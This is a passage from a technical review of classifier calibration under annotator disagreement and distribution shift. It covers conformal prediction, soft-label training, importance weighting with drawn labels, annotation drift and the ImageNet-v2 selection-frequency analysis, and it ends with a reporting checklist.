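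The published scores are consistent with a Brier score computed on drawn labels, which is higher by $1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2$ for each input. The extra amount depends only on the annotators, so it cancels when comparing two methods on the same data, but not when comparing scores between papers. RoBERTa's 0.520 and the 0.140 to 0.265 that Dogah's networks reach on ChaosNLI probably measure different things, so the gap may not mean that RoBERTa is much worse.

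### Sets of labels instead of one confidence

Voted labels cause the same problem for conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible labels instead of a single confidence. The user chooses an error rate $\alpha$, such as 10%, and the set should contain the label at least 90% of the time. A simple version scores each calibration example as 1 minus the model's probability for its label, then sets a threshold so that 90% of the scores are at or below it. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

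Suppose 70% of dermatologists call each of a group of moles benign, and a classifier gives every mole 0.9 for "benign" and 0.1 for "melanoma". With voted labels, every score is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.1 and each set contains only "benign". The set then includes a randomly chosen dermatologist's answer 70% of the time, below the 90% target. With drawn labels, 30% of the scores are 0.9, so the threshold rises to 0.9 and each set contains both classes.

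In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), Stutz and colleagues found this failure in a dermatology case study, where prediction sets based on voted labels too often left out critical conditions. Tao and colleagues reported a coverage shortfall of up to 10%. The remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws several labels for each calibration image from the annotator distribution.

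Drawing several labels per image complicates the guarantee. The usual proof requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Labels of the same image are more alike than labels of different images, which breaks this condition. According to *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), Stutz and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging p-values, which gives a guarantee of $1 - 2\alpha$. The factor of 2 is there because an average of dependent p-values is valid only after doubling. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the guaranteed coverage is 80% instead of 90%, though actual coverage can be higher. If only one label is drawn per image, the examples are exchangeable and the ordinary 90% guarantee applies.

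The 2025 paper replaces p-values with e-values, which are non-negative quantities whose expected value is at most 1 when the candidate label is correct. An average of e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on each other, so the method still works with several labels per image.

### Training on disagreement

All the corrections so far leave the classifier as it is. Training it on vote shares from the start could do more than a temperature can, because training can teach the classifier which inputs people disagree about. Singh and colleagues found gains on three datasets that suggest this. But they compared training on vote shares with training on voted labels without recalibrating either classifier, so a temperature fitted to the votes might have produced part of the improvement by itself.

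Recalibration is the less demanding first step. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studies people's judgements of how severe cyberbullying is, using Instagram comments from 2013 to 2015. A calibration step that needs only the number of votes for each label improved the Brier score by 0.007 for men and 0.005 for women. Calibrating first also helped on two other datasets. But a single shared distribution cannot show how one group's judgements differ from another's. Models of individual annotators can, but they require a record of who gave each answer, which the Instagram dataset lacks.

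Soft-label training is also hard to judge because collecting more votes corrects wrong labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separate the effect of these corrections from the effect of the soft labels themselves. They recruited 480 people to relabel handwritten digits from MNIST and artificial digits made by a neural network that blended two others. For each of the ten digits, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". The researchers then trained small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the new vote shares.

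On the MNIST digits that annotators disagreed about, the LeNet network matched the original labels 72.5% of the time when trained on those labels and 69.8% when trained on the new majority labels. When trained on vote shares, it matched them 73.7% or 74.7% of the time, depending on how much an "unsure" answer counted. The vote shares and the new majority labels have the same most popular digit, so comparing them isolates the effect of keeping the disagreement. Pavlovic and colleagues found larger benefits in calibration on difficult images and in consistency between training runs.

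Their artificial digits came with label distributions that another model had produced. The new annotators' most popular answer differed from the model's for about a third of these images. Like the failure of LS-TS on ISIC, this is a reason not to use a model's uncertainty in place of people's.

Soft-label training also helps less when there are few votes. In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to detect hate speech, using texts with at most five annotations each. The model's calibration improved slightly, but it remained highly confident about many texts on which annotators had disagreed. This may be partly because they computed the targets by applying a softmax to the vote counts, which turns a vote of three to two into 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 0.6 and 0.4.

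Khurana and colleagues therefore let the classifier abstain. A second model estimates how a crowd would label the text, and the classifier answers only if its own probabilities are close to that estimate. For hate speech, the estimate comes from small networks that each imitate one annotator who had labelled more than 2,000 texts. For sentence pairs, it comes from a network trained on ChaosNLI's 100 votes per pair. The method outperformed existing abstention methods on sentence pairs and roughly matched them on hate speech.

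### Disagreement about objects in an image

Object detectors draw boxes around things in an image and name them, so annotators have more to disagree about. Prokhorov and Kalinin (2026) point out in *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* that annotators may differ on whether an object is present, where its box belongs or what class it is. Nobody can count their votes until they have decided which boxes refer to the same object. The usual agreement measures treat two boxes as either matching or not, depending on how much they overlap. Prokhorov and Kalinin instead study a measure that gives graded penalties to boxes that match imperfectly or not at all.

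Disagreement about the class is easier to record once the boxes are fixed. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) collected at least 11 votes on the class of each box in four datasets, and up to 44 for some. Fewer than 1% of the boxes ended in a tie for the most popular class. But counting only ties as ambiguous is very narrow, since it excludes a box with a vote of six to five.

*Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) compares two ensembles, which combine the predictions of several detectors. The ensemble that captures each annotator's bias was better calibrated than the other and detected objects about as well. Its detectors disagree about borderline objects much as the annotators do, so the combined confidence is lower for those objects. Adding detectors hardly improved calibration, possibly because they all started from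 the same pretrained network. The computation needed for each prediction also rises in proportion to the number of detectors.

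## Correcting for changed inputs and ambiguous labels together

A doctor at the clinic may want to know how likely a colleague is to agree with the classifier. That probability has to be right for both the clinic's images and individual dermatologists' answers. Importance weights adjust the hospital's data to the clinic's images, and drawn labels adjust it to individual answers. Using both can change the result by much more than the sum of their separate effects.

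### Four estimates of accuracy

In the two-group example, the classifier's confidence is always 0.92, and hard inputs make up 20% of the source and 60% of the target. The classifier matches the voted label on 95% of easy inputs and 80% of hard ones.

Now suppose that annotators all agree on the easy inputs, but on each hard input 60% choose one label and 40% the other. The panels are large, so the voted label is always the majority's. On easy inputs the accuracy is 0.95 against either kind of label. On hard inputs, a randomly chosen annotator agrees with the classifier only

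$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$$

of the time. The source data then give four different estimates of accuracy:

| Labels | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Voted | 0.920 | 0.860 |
| Drawn | 0.872 | 0.716 |

The estimates measure different things. A panel's vote would match the classifier on 86% of the clinic's images. A single dermatologist would agree with the classifier on 87.2% of the hospital's images, but on only 71.6% of the clinic's. The classifier's confidence is 20.4 percentage points above this last rate.

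Weights alone remove 0.060 of this error, and drawn labels alone remove 0.048. That adds up to 0.108, barely more than half. The other 0.096 arises because the inputs that become more common are the ones people disagree about. Let $d(x)$ be the classifier's expected accuracy on an input against the voted label minus its expected accuracy against a drawn label. It is 0 for easy inputs and averages 0.80 − 0.56 = 0.24 for hard ones. Switching to drawn labels lowers the estimate by 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048 in the source and by 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144 in the target. Because the weights average 1 over the source, the difference is a covariance:

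$$\mathbb{E}_p[w\,d] - \mathbb{E}_p[d] = \text{Cov}_p(w, d) = 0.144 - 0.048 = 0.096.$$

If the shift is unrelated to disagreement, the covariance is zero and the two corrections add up. If the shift makes clear inputs more common, the covariance is negative, and making only one correction can be worse than making none. Suppose now that 60% of the hospital's inputs are hard, compared with 20% of the clinic's. A classifier calibrated on the hospital's voted labels has a confidence of 0.86, and a dermatologist at the clinic agrees with it 87.2% of the time, so its confidence is nearly right by luck. Using drawn labels without weights would lower the confidence to 0.716, which is 0.156 too low. Using weights with the voted labels would raise it to 0.92, which is 0.048 too high.

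### The combined procedure

The importance-weighting identity holds for drawn labels as it stands, as long as annotators in the source and the target have the same distribution $\pi$. The combined procedure therefore uses the weighted loss of Pampari and Ermon with drawn labels, and it has four steps:

1. Give each image in the source calibration set to one randomly chosen annotator and record the answer. If the project has kept individual votes, draw one of them at random.
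2. Train a discriminator on source and target inputs, turn its probabilities into weights $\hat w_i$, and compute the effective sample size.
3. Fit the temperature to the weighted log loss on the drawn labels $\tilde y_i$:
$$T^* = \arg\min_T \sum_i \hat w_i \bigl[-\log s_{\tilde y_i}(x_i; T)\bigr].$$
4. Have annotators at the target label a small random sample of target inputs, and compare the classifier's average confidence with how often they agree with it.

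In the example, the fitted temperature is 2.64, which lowers the confidence from 0.92 to 0.716. Using weights with voted labels would give a temperature of 1.35, and using drawn labels without weights would give 1.27.

Errors in the weights matter more with drawn labels than with voted labels, because accuracy differs more between easy and hard inputs. Suppose a weak discriminator leads to weights that put hard inputs at 40% of the target instead of 60%. The estimated accuracy would then be 0.89 instead of 0.86 with voted labels, and 0.794 instead of 0.716 with drawn labels, an error more than twice as large. If the discriminator cannot separate easy inputs from hard ones at all, every weight is 1 and the drawn-label estimate stays at 0.872.

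Estimates from a single label per image are also less precise here than without a shift. Tao and colleagues found that one drawn label per example worked about as well as all the votes, but their calibration examples all counted equally. In the example, 200 hard images out of 1,000 carry 60% of the weight. The standard error of the estimated accuracy is 2.3 percentage points with drawn labels and 1.7 with voted labels.

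Extra labels help most on the images with large weights. Collecting four more labels for each hard image, and averaging the five losses, would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points. Using the same 800 labels on new source images would reduce it only to 1.7. Choosing images by their weights does not bias the estimate, because the weights depend only on the inputs and each image keeps its total weight.

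### Checking on target labels

With 400 drawn labels from the target, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 0.716 is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.716 \times 0.284}{400}} = 0.044.$$

This is enough to rule out 0.860 and 0.872, the results of making only one correction, but not enough for a reliable ECE. If the confidences were spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin would hold about 27 labels, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average gap of about 0.07 by chance. Comparing overall confidence with overall accuracy, or using two or three wide bins, makes better use of a small sample.

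The 400 target labels also estimate the accuracy about as precisely as the 1,000 weighted source labels, without assuming anything about weights or annotators. A clinic that can collect that many labels could fit the temperature to them directly and collect another sample for the check. The weighted source data are more useful before the clinic has any labels, or when its dermatologists have time to label only a few dozen images.

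The check needs labels of the kind that the classifier is supposed to predict. If the clinic wants the chance of cancer, dermatologists' answers give a biased result. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) derives the size of this bias for two classes. Let $a$ be the probability that an annotator says "melanoma" for a benign mole, and $b$ the probability for a real melanoma. If a share $m$ of the moles with some score are melanomas, annotators say "melanoma" for a share

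$$a + (b - a)\,m.$$

If biopsies find melanoma in exactly 90% of the moles scored 0.9, then with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.8$, annotators would label only 73% of those moles "melanoma", and the score would seem 0.17 too high. The formula assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same at every score. This assumption fails if annotators make more mistakes on images that are also difficult for the classifier.

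### When the annotators change

The combined procedure assumes that the clinic's dermatologists would answer as the hospital's did. If the annotator distribution is $\pi_p$ in the source and $\pi_q$ in the target, the correct weight for an example is

$$\frac{q(x)\,\pi_q(y|x)}{p(x)\,\pi_p(y|x)} = w(x)\,\frac{\pi_q(y|x)}{\pi_p(y|x)}.$$

A discriminator given only inputs can estimate $w(x)$ but not the other ratio. Suppose the clinic adopts a guideline that settles most of the hard cases, so that the share of its dermatologists who choose the majority's label on hard inputs rises from 60% to 90%. Their labels then match the classifier's on 74% of hard inputs and 82.4% of all inputs. The combined procedure still gives a confidence of 0.716, which is 0.108 too low.

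*Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) uses the term "annotation drift" for changes in how people label data, which it reports happen as team members are replaced or the labelling procedure changes. Developers interviewed for the study recommend a procedure for converting old labels to the new standard, since otherwise a project can lose much of its data.

To build ImageNet, researchers showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, images with a proposed label and asked them to select the images that matched it. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. In 2019, another team measured an average selection frequency of 71% for images from ImageNet's validation set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) repeated the measurement with the same task and found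 an average of 85.2%. The later study screened workers by reputation and changed the mix of images they saw together, so the workers were not the only difference. But a model that correctly predicted the chance of selection under the earlier set-up would have underestimated it under the later one by about 14 percentage points on average, although the images came from the same collection.

A change in the list of allowed labels can be just as damaging. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, trained a classifier on tumours labelled with six subtypes. They tested it on two collections whose labelling standard has only five and omits "claudin-low", so every prediction of that subtype counted as a mistake. Setting its probability to zero and rescaling the others raised accuracy from 73.76% to 79.74% on one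 collection and from 63.16% to 68.42% on the other, without retraining.

Without labels, the predictions did not reveal that the claudin-low subtype was missing. A standard method for estimating class frequencies still assigned it 7.5% of the tumours, and two other detection methods also failed. Liu and colleagues conclude that the list of allowed labels has to come from the target's documentation. The labels in this case follow a gene-expression standard, so the cause was a change in the labelling rules, not a difference of opinion. Liu and colleagues also found in simulations that folding one class into a neighbouring class did more damage than dropping it. Rescaling probabilities cannot be expected to fix the effects of such a merger unless someone knows which classes were merged.

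An individual annotator's accuracy can also change, even within an hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) compares the accuracy of each of CIFAR-10H's 2,571 annotators on their first and last hundred images. For 18 of them, it fell by more than 10 percentage points. If everyone had the average accuracy of 94.9% throughout, chance would produce only one or two such drops. In a pool of thousands, 18 tired or careless people hardly affect the annotator distribution, but even one of them on a panel of three would change it noticeably.

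One can test directly for changed annotators by having the clinic's dermatologists label some of the hospital's images. Because both groups label the same images, a difference in their answers that is too large for chance must come from the annotators or their instructions. With one answer from each group on each of 400 hard images, the 95% margin on the difference is about 7 percentage points, easily small enough to detect a change from 60% to 90%.

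The same labels can correct the calibration. If the clinic's dermatologists label the hospital's calibration set, the labels follow $\pi_q$, and weighting by $w(x)$ is valid again. The clinic then needs labels for its own images only for the final check.

### Evidence from shifted image collections

Two well-known studies combine disagreement among annotators with a change of images, though neither tests the combined procedure. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected the annotators' votes for CIFAR-10H and trained eight kinds of image network on the vote shares and, for comparison, on single labels. They then tested the networks on image sets increasingly unlike the training images. The most distant set, ImageNet-Far, contains shrunken photographs of related but different things, with zebras counted as horses and gazelles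 as deer.

| Test images | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, vote shares | Log loss, single labels | Log loss, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The improvement is larger on the more distant images, which suggests that information about how people disagree helps a classifier with unfamiliar inputs. But the test images have one recorded label each, so the results do not show whether the classifier is less confident on images that people disagree about. ImageNet-Far is also not a pure covariate shift that weights could correct, because the training data contain no zebras.

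Much of the fall in log loss may come from reduced overconfidence, which temperature scaling could also have achieved. Giving each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 results in a log loss of 2.3, and on ImageNet-Far the networks trained on single labels had a higher loss than that. A very high temperature would have made their probabilities nearly equal, removing at least 0.6 of the 1.1 by which training on vote shares reduced the loss.

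Peterson and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on several kinds of label. These are the log losses on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of 2,000 images built to resemble CIFAR-10:

| Network | Single labels | Mixup | Average votes for the class | Votes for the image | One drawn label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ResNet (preact) | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
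| DenseNet | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| PyramidNet | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Drawn labels did at least as well as the full votes on all four networks, which supports using them when the images change. But votes for the individual image had no consistent advantage over the average votes for its class, so part of the benefit on new images seems to come from softer labels in general, not from information about which images people find ambiguous.

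The gain in accuracy is less certain. Singh and colleagues trained on the more ambiguous CIFAR-10H images and found an accuracy of 78.1% with vote shares and 78.5% with single labels, a difference well within the variation between runs. Pavlovic and colleagues argue that earlier gains, including those from CIFAR-10H, may come partly from correcting wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues show more directly that changing the images can also change how ambiguous they are. They studied ImageNet-v2, which another team built in 2019 to replicate ImageNet's test images. That team collected candidate images from Flickr and chose those whose selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Classifiers were still 11.7 percentage points less accurate on the new images.

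Much of the drop came from noise in the selection frequencies, which the 2019 team had measured with about ten workers per image. Many ordinary Flickr candidates are confusing or have the wrong label, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered out most such images. A Flickr image that eight of ten workers select is therefore more likely to have scored high by chance than an ImageNet image with the same score. As a result, matching the measured frequencies admits Flickr images whose true frequencies are lower.

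Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which true selection frequencies follow a Beta$(\alpha, \beta)$ distribution for the candidates and Beta$(\alpha + 1, \beta)$ for ImageNet. With $n$ workers per image, the frequencies of the chosen images follow the mixture

$$\frac{n}{n + \alpha + \beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha + \beta}{n + \alpha + \beta}\,p_{\text{candidates}}(s).$$

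If $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and $n = 10$, 29% of the mixture still has the unfiltered candidates' distribution. More workers reduce this share but never remove it. The real data behave the same way, since using five workers instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points.

They then collected 40 new judgements for each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, although the earlier measurements had put ImageNet-v2 two points ahead. To find out how much this mattered, they reweighted the accuracy on ImageNet-v2 to match ImageNet's selection frequencies:

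$$\int P(\text{correct} \mid s, \text{v2})\; p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)\, ds.$$

This is importance weighting with the selection frequency as the only input. Using the 40 judgements directly reduced the drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Even 40 judgements leave some noise, and modelling it statistically reduced the drop further, to 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5. The difference in selection frequency therefore accounts for about 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

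In the two-group example, ImageNet-v2 corresponds to a set with more hard images. Classifiers were less accurate on images with lower selection frequencies, so the shift and the disagreement had related effects. Kang and Mussmann describe a similar pattern in language, citing the 2020 study that introduced ChaosNLI, where models were almost perfect on sentence pairs with high agreement and no better than chance on those with low agreement. A shift towards disputed inputs should therefore lower accuracy against both voted and drawn labels.

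The ImageNet result concerns accuracy rather than confidence, and a low selection frequency can mean that the label is wrong or that the image is ambiguous. The result also shows a problem with including disagreement in the importance weights. A vote share from a few annotators is noisy, so matching source and target on it still leaves a difference in their true levels of disagreement.

### Studies that vary both

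No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the inputs and the ambiguity of the labels together and measure calibration. Dong and colleagues change the inputs but score against one recorded label, while Tao and colleagues compare kinds of label without changing the inputs. Dogah notes that the earlier studies of calibration under shift do not consider a change in the label distribution, but Dogah's own comparison on ChaosNLI does not separate the effects of inputs and labels.

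The closest work, *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026), is theoretical. It considers a set of possible input distributions and a set of possible labellers, and bounds the total variation distance between the resulting joint distributions of inputs and labels. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance between two joint distributions is at most the distance between their input distributions plus the expected disagreement between their labellers.

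The expected disagreement depends on the inputs, which Venkatesh and colleagues call a "gating effect". Suppose two dermatologists agree on every easy image and differ on half the hard ones. They disagree on 10% of the hospital's images but 30% of the clinic's, because more of the clinic's images are hard, even though both dermatologists read images the same way in both places. A hospital that measured their disagreement on its own patients would underestimate how much it matters at the clinic. The same interaction produced the extra 0.096 in the two-group example.

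The theory has been tested only on synthetic data so far, and none of the tests measured calibration. In one test, a bell-shaped distribution of inputs moves along a line, and two labellers put the boundary between the classes at different points on that line. Each shift in the inputs is the same size, but the distance between the joint distributions rises sharply when the inputs fall between the two boundaries. Venkatesh and colleagues also checked their bounds on 40,000 simulated pairs of distributions.

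They also suggest measuring how often pairs of annotators disagree, and calculate that about 375 inputs are enough to estimate the highest pairwise rate among ten annotators to within 0.1. This rate is only an upper limit on how much the annotators' label distributions differ. Two dermatologists who each independently choose "benign" with probability 0.6 disagree 48% of the time, although their label distributions are identical. A high rate of disagreement therefore does not show that $\pi$ has changed between settings.

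Researchers could run much of the missing experiment on ChaosNLI, whose SNLI and MNLI parts contain different kinds of text. On the SNLI part, they could fit temperatures to majority-vote labels and to labels drawn from the annotators' votes, each with and without importance weights. They could then compare the ECEs of the four versions on the MNLI part, measured against drawn labels. ChaosNLI includes only disputed pairs, so a full test would also need clear examples with many votes each.

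### Choosing a correction and reporting it

The right correction depends on whether the inputs have changed and whether competent annotators disagree. The table applies when users want to predict an individual annotator's answer.

| Inputs | Labels | Fit the temperature to | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Clear | Source labels | The inputs change later |
| Changed | Clear | Weighted source labels | Poor weights, or target inputs that never occur in the source |
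| Unchanged | Ambiguous | One drawn label per source example | Different annotators or guidelines in use |
| Changed | Ambiguous | One drawn label per source example, with weights | All of the above, with errors in the weights costing more |

Readers can only interpret a calibration figure if they know which inputs and labels it refers to. A calibration report should state:

- what the labels record: a vote (and of how many people), one annotator's answer, or a fact such as a biopsy result;
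- who the annotators were in each setting, what instructions they had and which labels they could choose;
- how the target inputs differ from the source inputs, and whether any of them have no counterpart in the source;
- how the weights were estimated, the largest weight and the effective sample size;
- the calibration error before and after correction, with a proper scoring rule computed on the same labels;
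- the number of labelled target inputs in the final check, how they were chosen and the margin of error;
- the gap between confidence and accuracy on clear and disputed inputs separately, where several votes per input are available.
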